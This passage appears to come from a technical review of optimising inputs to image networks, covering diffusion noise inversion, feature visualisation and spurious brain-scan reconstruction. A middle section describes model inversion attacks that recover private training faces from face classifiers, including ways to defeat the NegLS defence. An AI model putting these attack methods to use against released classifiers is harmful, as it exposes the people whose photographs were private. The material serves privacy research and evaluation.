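They call the replacement an upper bound on the divergence, but the printed formula can't be one in general, because exchanging z and z₀ reverses its sign and a KL divergence is never negative. In practice the penalty discourages S from falling but rewards any rise. If σₜ is the noise level at each step, each term is the squared length of the noise that the network predicts, so the penalty resembles a norm penalty applied throughout the denoising process instead of only at the start.

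The method still seems to work better than DNO. Zhai and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, image models from 2022 and 2023, with 50 updates per image. They report win rates above 60% against strong competing methods. People in human studies preferred the method's images in 80.30% of comparisons with methods such as DNO. Its aesthetic ratings were lower than DNO's, as one would expect if some of DNO's high ratings came from exploiting the score.

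A method that hardly changed the image would also keep the fly, so it matters whether the optimisation still improved the image. GPT-4o compared each method's results with images from the unmodified model, on prompts for pictures of animals. Zhai and colleagues' method had a higher win rate than DNO, so it appears to have improved the pictures.

### Structure left in recovered noise

Inversion doesn't maximise a rating, but the noise it recovers can still be unlike Gaussian noise. Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026), in *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, studied inputs with less fine detail than the desired output. They used microscope images at 8, 16 and 32 times lower resolution, and line drawings of shoes. They inverted each image under the label for its own type, then decoded the noise under the label for the detailed type.

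The recovered noise contained a blurred imprint of the input, and the decoded images were too smooth. Bourriez and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on 2,000 recovered noise maps and found that a few directions held most of the variance, whereas Gaussian noise spreads it equally over all of them. The concentration was greater for inputs with less detail. They also compared the lengths of the noise maps with those expected of Gaussian samples, and used a decorrelation score to measure the dependence between patches of the same map.

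The decorrelation score was strongly correlated with the amount of realistic fine detail in the decoded images, so less structure in the noise went with better texture. (The paper describes a high decorrelation score as a sign of structure in one place and of its absence in another. Only the second reading fits its results.)

Bourriez and colleagues compared ordinary inversion with methods that add fresh randomness, and found that changing the noise also changed the texture. This suggests that the correlation does not arise only because poor inputs cause both problems. Adding randomness improved the decorrelation score in 100% of comparisons, fine detail in 93.8% and the test on lengths in 75%. The match to the input's overall layout improved in only 37.5%, so the texture came back but the image's structure often suffered.

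They trace the problem to networks that predict the noise. Networks that predict the clean image largely avoided it, but they changed the layout more. A small calculation suggests why. Each inversion step needs the network's prediction at the next, noisier point, but that point isn't known yet, so the step uses the prediction at the current point. Suppose a coarse feature varies across the source images with a standard deviation of 1 and a fine detail with one of 0.001, and one step raises the noise level from 0.01 to 0.1. The table gives the factor by which each should grow, and the factor by which it does grow if the network makes the best possible predictions.

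| Part of the image | Correct factor | Network predicts noise | Network predicts clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse feature | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.089 |
| Fine detail | 9.95 | 1.90 | 10.0 |

A network that predicts noise preserves the coarse feature almost perfectly but leaves the fine detail five times too weak. Over several steps, this error would produce noise that looks like a blurred copy of the input. A network that predicts the clean image gets the fine detail right but makes the coarse feature about 8% too strong. This example is only an illustration, because real images aren't Gaussian, but it reproduces both errors that Bourriez and colleagues found.

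Their remedy uses a norm penalty. At each step of the inversion, they penalise

(‖ε̂‖² − d)²,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, and they add a second penalty for drifting from the input's coarse structure. If the two gradients oppose each other, they remove the conflicting part from each. They report that this restores realistic texture and preserves the layout on both the microscope images and the shoes.

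On its own, the norm penalty would not rule out a blurred copy of the input if the copy had the right length. It can help here because noise without fine detail is too short. Strengthening either the coarse structure or the fine detail could correct the length, but the second penalty discourages changes to the coarse structure, so it is easier to make up the missing length by adding fine detail.

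## Recovering training faces from a classifier

A company that trains a face classifier on private photographs might release the network but withhold the photographs to protect the people in them. In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to recover those people's faces from the network. The attacker uses activation maximisation to search for an image that the classifier confidently assigns to one person's class. The attack succeeds if the image shows what the person typically looks like, even if it matches no particular photograph.

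In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) try to explain why searching for a classifier's training faces works over a generator's codes but not over pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues recovered small greyscale faces from shallow networks by searching over pixels, but the same approach usually gives meaningless images with deep networks trained on colour photographs. Since 2020, most attacks have instead searched the codes of a GAN trained on public photographs of other people. The generator provides the features that faces share, so the search needs the classifier only for those that distinguish the target person.

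### Steps along the generator's surface

A generator with k code entries and d pixel values can only produce images on a surface of at most k dimensions. At the image x = G(z), a small change to the code entry zᵢ moves the image in the direction ∂G/∂zᵢ. These k directions are the columns of the d × k Jacobian J, and they span the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the surface at x.

Let g be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

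∇_z L = Jᵀg.

Each entry is the dot product of g with one column of J, so any part of g perpendicular to all the columns drops out. A step of size η then changes the image by approximately

−ηJJᵀg,

which is a combination of the columns and therefore lies in the tangent space.

For the two-pixel generator G(z) = (0.5 + 0.2z, 0.5 − 0.2z), J is the single column (0.2, −0.2). Suppose g = (3, 1). This is the sum of (1, −1), which lies along the surface, and (2, 2), which would change the brightness of both pixels equally. Multiplying g by JJᵀ gives (0.08, −0.08), which removes the (2, 2) part, whereas a pixel search would follow both parts.

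Peng and colleagues found that the pixel gradients of face classifiers look like noise, and they describe the search over codes as implicitly denoising them. They call JJᵀ an unnormalised projector because it also rescales what it keeps. If the generator changes the image ten times as fast in one direction as in another, JJᵀ magnifies the gradient in the first direction 100 times as much. The search therefore favours the directions in which the generator changes the image fastest, whether or not those changes help identify the person.

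### How well gradients align with the surface

To measure alignment, Peng and colleagues used a true projection P, which keeps the tangent part of g at its original size. They computed P from the singular value decomposition of J, which supplies perpendicular directions of unit length for the tangent space. The alignment score is

‖Pg‖/‖g‖,

the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. It is 1 for a gradient along the surface and 0 for one perpendicular to it. In the two-pixel example it is 0.45.

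A random direction scores about √(k/d), which is 0.090 for a DCGAN with 100 code entries and 64 × 64 pixel colour images, and 0.058 for a StyleGAN with 512 entries and 224 × 224 colour images. Classifiers with ordinary training scored only slightly higher, and their scores stayed low throughout the search while their confidence in the target person rose steadily.

At a score of 0.058, the tangent part holds about 0.3% of the gradient's squared length. The search can still succeed because it ignores the other 99.7%. But a low score doesn't prove that the discarded part is noise. Guth and colleagues found nearly full dimension around densely textured images, so some of the discarded part may concern real detail that the generator can't produce.

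### Training classifiers for alignment

Peng and colleagues' hypothesis is that a classifier is easier to invert when its gradients align better with the generator's surface. They tested it by fine-tuning face classifiers to minimise

cross-entropy − β × alignment,

where β is a weight. The generator that the attacker will use is unknown during training, so they estimated the tangent space of natural images with the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. For 64 × 64 images its code has 256 entries, which gives a random baseline of 0.144. Two of the classifiers started at about 0.15 and 0.18.

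To save computation, the paper aligns the sum of the gradients of all the class scores instead of each gradient separately. The sum is a loose substitute. If the manifold runs along the first axis, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a score of 0.71, their sum has a score of 1, and their difference has a score of 0. The gradients' difference matters because cross-entropy depends only on differences between class scores. This example also contradicts the paper's presentation of the sum's score as no higher than the average of the separate scores. The substitute still worked to some extent, since alignment during later searches rose too.

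The table shows results for a FaceNet classifier of 100 people. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same people, assigns to the target person. As *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) explains, the second classifier guards against images that fool only the network under attack. The last column gives the distance in feature space from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of the target person.

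| Classifier | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Distance to nearest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% | 1,452 |
| Aligned, model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% | 1,414 |
| Aligned, model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% | 1,408 |
| Aligned, model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% | 1,614 |

Nearly doubling the alignment raised attack accuracy by less than three percentage points, and raising it further made the attack much less successful. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to model C's lower accuracy, since a classifier that recognises people less well contains less information about them. They found the same rise and fall with another architecture, IR152. The evidence for the hypothesis is still modest, because they ran only one attack per model and the aligned models had extra fine-tuning that the ordinary one did not.

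Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) provide indirect support in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They suggest that gradients concentrated on meaningful directions make a classifier both easier to invert and more adversarially robust, meaning more resistant to tiny pixel changes designed to alter its answer. In their experiments, more robust classifiers tended to reveal more about their training faces. They also caution that alignment with the generator's surface is not the same as alignment with the manifold of real data. Peng and colleagues trained for an estimate of alignment with the data manifold but measured alignment with the generator's surface during attacks.

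### Averaging gradients during the search

AlignMI, also by Peng and colleagues, leaves the classifier unchanged. At each step it makes many slightly altered copies of the current image and averages their gradients. One version adds random noise to the copies, and the other crops, flips and rotates them. Gradient components that vary randomly between copies tend to cancel, while consistent ones remain.

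In six high-resolution tests (three classifiers on each of two sets of celebrity photographs), the noise version raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points and the cropping version raised it by 5.2 to 12.7, but the searches took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. Results at low resolution were mixed. In one test, the noise version raised accuracy from 60.5% to 76.8% while the cropping version lowered it slightly, and several other tests showed small losses. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reconstructions in these cases were already so poor that altering them further made the gradients less informative.

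Both versions raised the alignment score, but better alignment may not fully explain the improvement. The search over codes discards the off-manifold part of the gradient even without averaging. Averaging also changes the objective, because the classifier has to recognise the person in all the altered copies. Like Flovik's random shifts in pixel searches, this makes it harder for the search to exploit classifier quirks that depend on exact pixel positions.

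AlignMI made much less difference against NegLS, a defence that suppresses the gradients the search relies on. Attack accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 10.6%. Smith and colleagues raised accuracy against the same defence from 10.5% to 69.2% by changing how the search optimises the code, without changing the generator or the classifier. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that training faces can't be recovered from a classifier.

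### Natural faces of the wrong person

A search that stays on the generator's manifold can still find the wrong face. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that did not look like the target person and gave them to separate evaluation classifiers. Three such classifiers assigned 74% to 98% of them to the target. The rate was below 1% for ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random target identity. These reconstructions are face-like fooling images that transfer between networks trained on the same people. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space can't prevent them, because it removes only changes that the generator can't produce.

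Attack accuracy can therefore overstate how much a classifier reveals, but it can also understate how much. Smith and colleagues used two evaluation classifiers to score the same reconstructions from an adversarially trained network. The standard classifier recognised the target in 43.0% of the reconstructions, and the adversarially trained one did so in 90.1%. Small differences in attack accuracy, including those between Peng and colleagues' aligned models, may partly reflect the choice of evaluator.

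### When the generator itself changes

The tangent-space argument applies to a fixed generator, but some attacks also retrain the generator with an entropy loss, which is lower for images that the classifier under attack labels confidently. In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025), this loss raised the generator's FID from 8.88 to 33.73 and produced visible artefacts. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss pushing the generated images off their original manifold. A penalty on the code would not help, because retraining changes the image that even an ordinary code decodes to.

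Their remedy is natural gradient descent. They replace the gradient of the entropy loss with respect to the image, ∂L/∂G(z), with

H⁻¹ · ∂L/∂G(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared LPIPS distance from the original image. If a change in one direction adds 100 times as much to that squared distance as an equal change in another, the update in the first direction is 100 times smaller relative to its gradient. The effect resembles that of the Mahalanobis penalty on StyleGAN codes. The remedy brought the FID down to 10.98, close to the original value but not equal to it.

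For a VGG16 classifier, adding the entropy loss alone lowered the generator's attack accuracy from 97.7% to 49.6%. The natural-gradient version kept accuracy at 97.7% and increased coverage, the share of training photographs with a similar reconstruction, from 0.32 to 0.39. Some of that increase may come from pooling images from the original and retrained generators. By Li and colleagues' measure, most training photographs still had no matching reconstruction, so the attack recovers a person's typical appearance much more reliably than individual photographs.

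### Direction, length and normality

A norm penalty acts only on a code's length, while the Jacobian restricts each step to changes that the generator can produce, however long the code is. Restricting the direction therefore keeps static out of a GAN search even without a norm penalty, but it doesn't keep the code in range. For example, the two-pixel generator's surface is a straight line, and a search can follow it to the code 497.5 without leaving the tangent space. A search that needs natural images has to restrict both the direction of each step and the length of the code.

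The tangent space also gives no protection when the code is as large as the image. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched the starting noise of a diffusion model that makes 256 × 256 pixel faces, so the code and the image each have 196,608 entries. If the sampler is deterministic and reversible, the tangent space is the whole space of images, so every gradient has an alignment score of 1 and the projection removes nothing. JJᵀ still weakens directions in which the generator responds little, but it no longer excludes any.

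Wang and colleagues targeted an embedding, the list of numbers that a face recognition network stores to identify a person. Images found by a simple search over the noise matched other photographs of the target person in 99.6% of comparisons on the network under attack, but in only 61% to 75% on three other networks. The images also had severe artefacts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to codes that no longer resemble Gaussian noise.

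They therefore selected starting codes with D'Agostino's K² test, which measures the skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (weight in the tails) of a code's entries and converts them to a p-value. But doubling every entry or sorting the entries by size leaves the p-value unchanged, so the test cannot detect unusual length or spatial structure.

The selection also has little statistical justification. Gaussian samples have p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so about 0.1% should reach the threshold of 0.999 by chance. In the experiment 0.08% did, which means the test was mostly selecting among equally valid samples. With the test alone, accuracy on other photographs of the person was 82.5%, compared with 82.8% for random codes. Adding a face detector raised it to 84.4%.

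A code can also pass the test and decode to an unrecognisable face. Wang and colleagues show four images in which the detector found no face, from codes with p-values between 0.13 and 0.70, all of which pass at the usual 5% threshold. Even when codes passed at 0.999, about a quarter of their images fell short of an equally strict threshold for face detection, although many of those images may still have shown a face.

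Wang and colleagues found that even codes that started with very high p-values on a normality test lost normality during the search, and that larger distortions went with worse artefacts. Limiting the length of the total change to 35, about 8% of the code's usual length, preserved normality better than limiting each entry's change to 0.15. Both searches matched the target embedding almost equally well, but accuracy on other photographs was 84.4% with the first limit and 75.3% with the second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit's shape, because the second limit allowed a total change of up to 66.5, nearly twice as much as the first. Raising the first limit to 40 increased accuracy to 86.1%, but the pictures had more visible artefacts.

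## Testing whether optimised images are natural to people and to the network

Feature visualisation uses activation maximisation to show people what a unit responds to. The image is useful only if a person can recognise something in it and what they recognise comes from the network. Making the image more natural helps people recognise something, but it can also make what they recognise less likely to come from the network.

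### Fixing the spectrum

The usual starting point is a method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. It uses the Fourier transform to describe an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. The search adjusts both, giving extra weight to low frequencies, and alters the image at random between steps. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that this method fails on large modern networks. With a vision transformer (ViT), the images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs, a problem the team had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

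Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases. It looks for the phases φ that maximise

a(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))), with r = E|F(x)|,

where F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ is its inverse, and E is the average over photographs x. Fel and colleagues leave the phase free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Their search also adds noise and takes random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average.

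This is a hard constraint, like the projections used on diffusion noise, so no gain in activation can outweigh it and there is no weight λ to tune. It also makes the older penalties on image length and total variation with β = 2 redundant. Both quantities depend only on the Fourier magnitudes, provided that total variation treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, so they stay constant throughout the search.

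For the two-pixel camera, the Fourier transform is the sum and difference of the pixels. Every real picture has a sum of about 1 and a difference of about 0.8 or −0.8. Fixing the magnitudes at 1 and 0.8 leaves only (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and their negatives. This excludes both (100, −99) and the grey (0.5, 0.5) that the L2 penalty selects.

Full-size images have far more freedom, so random phases with natural magnitudes can produce cloudy texture. The constraint is also too strict, because it excludes nearly every real photograph. A picture of the sky, for example, has weaker high frequencies than average, and a picture of gravel has stronger ones. The constant magnitudes ensure only that each frequency has its average natural strength, although *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that retells the method, says they ensure that the images "lie in the space of natural images".

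Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method and with a search over pixels, using 500 images. The first score in the table is the distance, measured in the network's intermediate layers, from an image to the nearest photograph of its class. The last column gives the range of accuracies that six other classifiers achieved when labelling the images.

| Network | Method | Distance to class photographs | FID | Accuracy on other classifiers |
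|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.7 | 64–96% |
| FlexiViT | 2017 method | 1,815 | 250.3 | 25–61% |
| FlexiViT | Pixel search | 1,866 | 247.1 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.7 | 48–84% |
| ViT | 2017 method | 1,817 | 257.8 | 25–62% |
| ViT | Pixel search | 1,920 | 268.6 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.7 | 82–97% |
| ResNetV2 | 2017 method | 1,837 | 318.2 | 20–64% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixel search | 1,933 | 346.4 | – |

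MACO's images transferred to other classifiers much better than the 2017 method's. Their FID was only 2% to 8% lower, and 500 images are too few to measure it reliably. Scores above 200 are also very far from those of photographs.

An ablation on FlexiViT suggests that the crops and noise improved the FID more than the fixed magnitudes did. MACO's FID was about 210 with crops and noise, 299.2 without the crops, and 324.5 without either. The 2017 method without its random alterations scored slightly better, at 312.5. Removing the crops and noise from MACO also raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7. As in the pixel searches, the images that best met the objective were less natural.

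### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its features have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising an activation. The real images are either random photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a unit. The method matches the distribution separately for each channel, which holds one filter's responses at every position.

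The loss compares each channel's values in the current image with those in a real one, after sorting both sets. Suppose a channel that detects ears has the values 3, 0 and 2 at three positions in the current image, and 0, 5 and 1 in the real one. The loss pairs the largest value with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The targets for the current image are therefore 5, 0 and 1, and the mean squared error is 5/3. This discourages repetition, because an image tiled with ears has high values at many positions, whereas a photograph of one dog has them at only a few. Within a channel, the loss ignores where the high values are, which may be why VITAL, like the methods it competes with, still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

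For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Otherwise the optimised image might include grass just because the animals in the real images stand on it. They also add total variation and L2 penalties, but only to remove leftover noise and small artefacts.

CLIP, a network that matches images with text, served as a check independent of the network under study. It correctly classified 66.6% of the images VITAL produced for a ResNet-50, close to the 69.1% for real photographs. It did so for 12.9% of MACO's images and 29.9% of those from DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics. In a user study, 58 people rated VITAL's images higher than those of the other methods. When they described images without knowing the class, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the true label.

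An image can have natural statistics inside a network without being recognisable. For DenseNet121, Görgün and colleagues computed FID with a classifier's features instead of Inception-v3's. DeepInversion scored 0.20 and VITAL 0.27 (lower is better), but CLIP recognised only 10.0% of DeepInversion's images, compared with 58.7% of VITAL's.

The results for MACO differ sharply between the two papers. In Görgün and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29.4% of the MACO images made for it. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers correctly classified at least 82% of the images made with a ResNetV2. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, so MACO's performance may depend heavily on the set-up.

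Both methods could hide features that a researcher wants to find. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. VITAL reproduces features of the reference images, so if a unit also responds to something absent from those images, the visualisation probably won't include it.

### How a network processes an optimised image

A visualisation is meant to explain how a network processes photographs, so the network should process both in much the same way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They used the 2017 method to make images for the class outputs, then measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce in the same layer. For each layer they reported

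(s_vis − s_diff)/(s_same − s_diff),

where s_vis is the similarity between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of one class, and s_diff is that between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other. At 0, it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

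The scores were near 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The rise is unsurprising, because the search optimises the final output. The low scores in the first few layers may not matter much, since two cat photographs can have quite different edges and colours. The low scores in the middle layers are the main problem, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, and a good cat image should activate the same part detectors as a photograph.

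Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, and they applied it only to the 2017 method. VITAL's images should do better on the test, but partly because VITAL's loss directly matches activations in earlier layers.

They also built networks whose visualisations are misleading. One design starts with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. The new unit computes

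A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. The search starts from noise, where E is 0, so A equals D and the search produces a doughnut. A researcher would conclude that the unit detects doughnuts, although it responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, so that every unit had the wrong visualisation, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

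Their second design needs no classifier. They added a second response to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a threshold higher than any photograph they tested reaches. Optimised images do reach it, because they activate units far more strongly than photographs do. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change. A search that kept activations within the range of photographs would probably avoid this trick, though not the first one.

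These networks are artificial, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit. Suppose a unit's response lies between 0 and 1, and a visualisation shows the two images that produce the lowest and highest responses. Guessing 0.5 for any other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. No rule based on the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, because another network can have the same two extreme images and very different responses to other images. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations may still help with the networks people train in practice. Making the images more natural doesn't remove the limit, because the photograph that activates a unit most doesn't determine its response to other photographs.

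### Whether the images help people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict what activates a channel of Inception-V1. In the first experiment, ten participants saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were correct 82% of the time when the references were optimised images, 92% when they were photographs that strongly activate the channel, and close to the chance level of 50% without references. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

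A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. But the task may favour photographs, because the correct answer is itself a photograph that strongly activates the channel, and it may resemble the reference photographs in ways unrelated to the channel.

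In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that depends more on knowing which part of a picture matters. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy that would activate a given unit in the network more. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, with 50 crowdworkers in each main condition.

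The crowdworkers were right 67% of the time with optimised images. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch all gave 66% to 67%. With no references, accuracy was 60%, and choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63%. The researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the small benefit of the references.

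Fel and colleagues adapted this test for MACO. In a pilot with the original rule for placing the squares, people without reference images scored 83%, so the researchers moved one square to make the choice harder. In the test with 174 participants, images from the 2017 method did not significantly improve performance compared with seeing no images. MACO's images raised the odds of a correct answer to about 2.0 to 2.5 times the odds without images.

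This is good evidence that MACO's images are more informative than the older ones, but only for class outputs. Someone who recognises a peacock in the image can work out that covering the peacock will affect the output. The two earlier studies instead tested units inside the network, which have no names. Fel and colleagues also didn't include a condition with photographs as references, so their study doesn't show whether MACO's images are better than real examples.

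### Natural images that owe little to the target

Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both avoided generators like the one in DGN-AM, because a strong generator can make an image look natural whatever the target.

The clearest demonstration comes from attempts to use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is seeing. A regression model translates the brain activity into a code, which a diffusion model turns into an image. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such methods from 2023, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both methods captured the subject of the test photographs in NSD, the dataset on which their developers had reported success.

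Shirakawa and colleagues then used a dataset whose test images came from categories absent from the training images. The reconstructions still looked realistic but were mostly wrong. Even when a person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture of something else. iCNN, an older method from the same laboratory, searches for an image whose VGG19 features match those predicted from brain activity. Its pictures looked less realistic but resembled the originals on both datasets.

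NSD's lack of variety made the problem hard to notice. Its images formed about 40 clusters, each of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe, and the training and test images fell largely into the same clusters. A linear regression of this kind predicts the code

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ,

where the yᵢ are the codes of the training images and the weights mᵢ depend on the new brain activity. The prediction is therefore always a combination of training codes. If those codes cover only a few kinds of content, the regression mostly chooses among known categories, and the diffusion model invents the details.

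When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from the training data, they often could not identify any of that cluster's images as belonging to it from the predicted codes. Scores on a common measure of accuracy were still above chance. That measure counts a predicted code as correct if it is closer to the right image than to one other test image, so a rough resemblance can be enough.

They also ran a test with no usable brain signal. They shuffled each voxel's values among the test images, which destroyed the link between a scan and its photograph, and generated five images from each shuffled scan. Choosing the image most similar to the photograph, the same selection used for StableDiffusionReconstruction with real scans, still gave convincing examples.

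Finally, they gave the generators the true codes of the test photographs, which removes any error from decoding brain activity. The two diffusion methods produced images with the right subject but not the right appearance, while iCNN came close to the originals. The diffusion methods therefore could not have reproduced what the person saw even if the codes had been decoded perfectly. Most of this evidence is example pictures, and it covers only two methods, but the shuffling and the true-code test are simple controls that apply to any generator.

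Later work explains that realism is a poor test because genuine and spurious reconstructions pass it about equally often. Identifying the right image among 100 candidates is a better test. In an example from *Phantom Evidence* (2026), it succeeds about 90% of the time for a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time for a spurious one, so a success is 90 times as likely if the reconstruction is genuine. The candidates also need to be similar to each other. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, points out that a typical image of the right category can satisfy standard similarity scores and can be enough to identify a picture among candidates from other categories.

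The same reasoning applies to network inversion. A researcher can replace the target with one that carries no information, or with a very different network, and check whether the images change. When Nguyen and colleagues tested DGN-AM on networks trained with altered photographs, the images did change, so the generator did not fully determine them.

### Visualising features inside a diffusion model

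The network under study can also be the generator itself. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the layer's raw channels with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and searched over the code that the model's decoder turns into an image. Most entries of this code normally lie between −3 and 3. Values outside that range gave oversaturated, overexposed pictures, so they added two penalties on the code z:

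range: the mean of ReLU(|z| − 3)²

moment: |mean(z)| + |sd(z) − 1|.

The range penalty is zero for ordinary values and grows with the square of any excess. The moment penalty is zero only if the entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which also fixes the code's length at √d. Unlike a penalty on length alone, it penalises the all-ones code. But both penalties are zero for a code with 1 throughout the left half of the grid and −1 throughout the right half.

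Penalties on the code's values were not enough alone. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that searches from random noise always ended in high-frequency noise, so they had to start from an image that the diffusion model produced while they artificially strengthened the chosen feature. Filtering high frequencies out of the gradient helped in most comparisons, and small random shifts, rotations and rescalings also improved the results.

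The best settings depended on the target. Raw channels benefited from a mild total variation penalty and gradient smoothing, while autoencoder features looked better with the moment penalty and without the other two. For one autoencoder feature, stronger random alterations and the moment penalty turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appear in the dataset images that activate the feature.

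When the search starts from a generated image, some of what appears in the result may already have been in that image. For a feature that seems to detect human figures, the starting images were mostly a uniform grey-blue, yet the search produced human figures at two of the three denoising stages tested. Those figures probably come from the feature. At the third stage, the search produced a plain image that resembled the starting one.

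The optimised images still activated the features unusually strongly. One autoencoder feature, which seems to detect diagonal compositions, reached an activation of 10.6, while its normal maximum is 3 to 4. The images optimised for it showed diagonal strokes at every stage, and the dataset images that activate it share little besides a diagonal layout, which supports this interpretation. However, Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all their results by eye and did not compare the paths that optimised and ordinary images take through the model. The activations inside the network may have been well outside their normal range even though the code was kept within its own.
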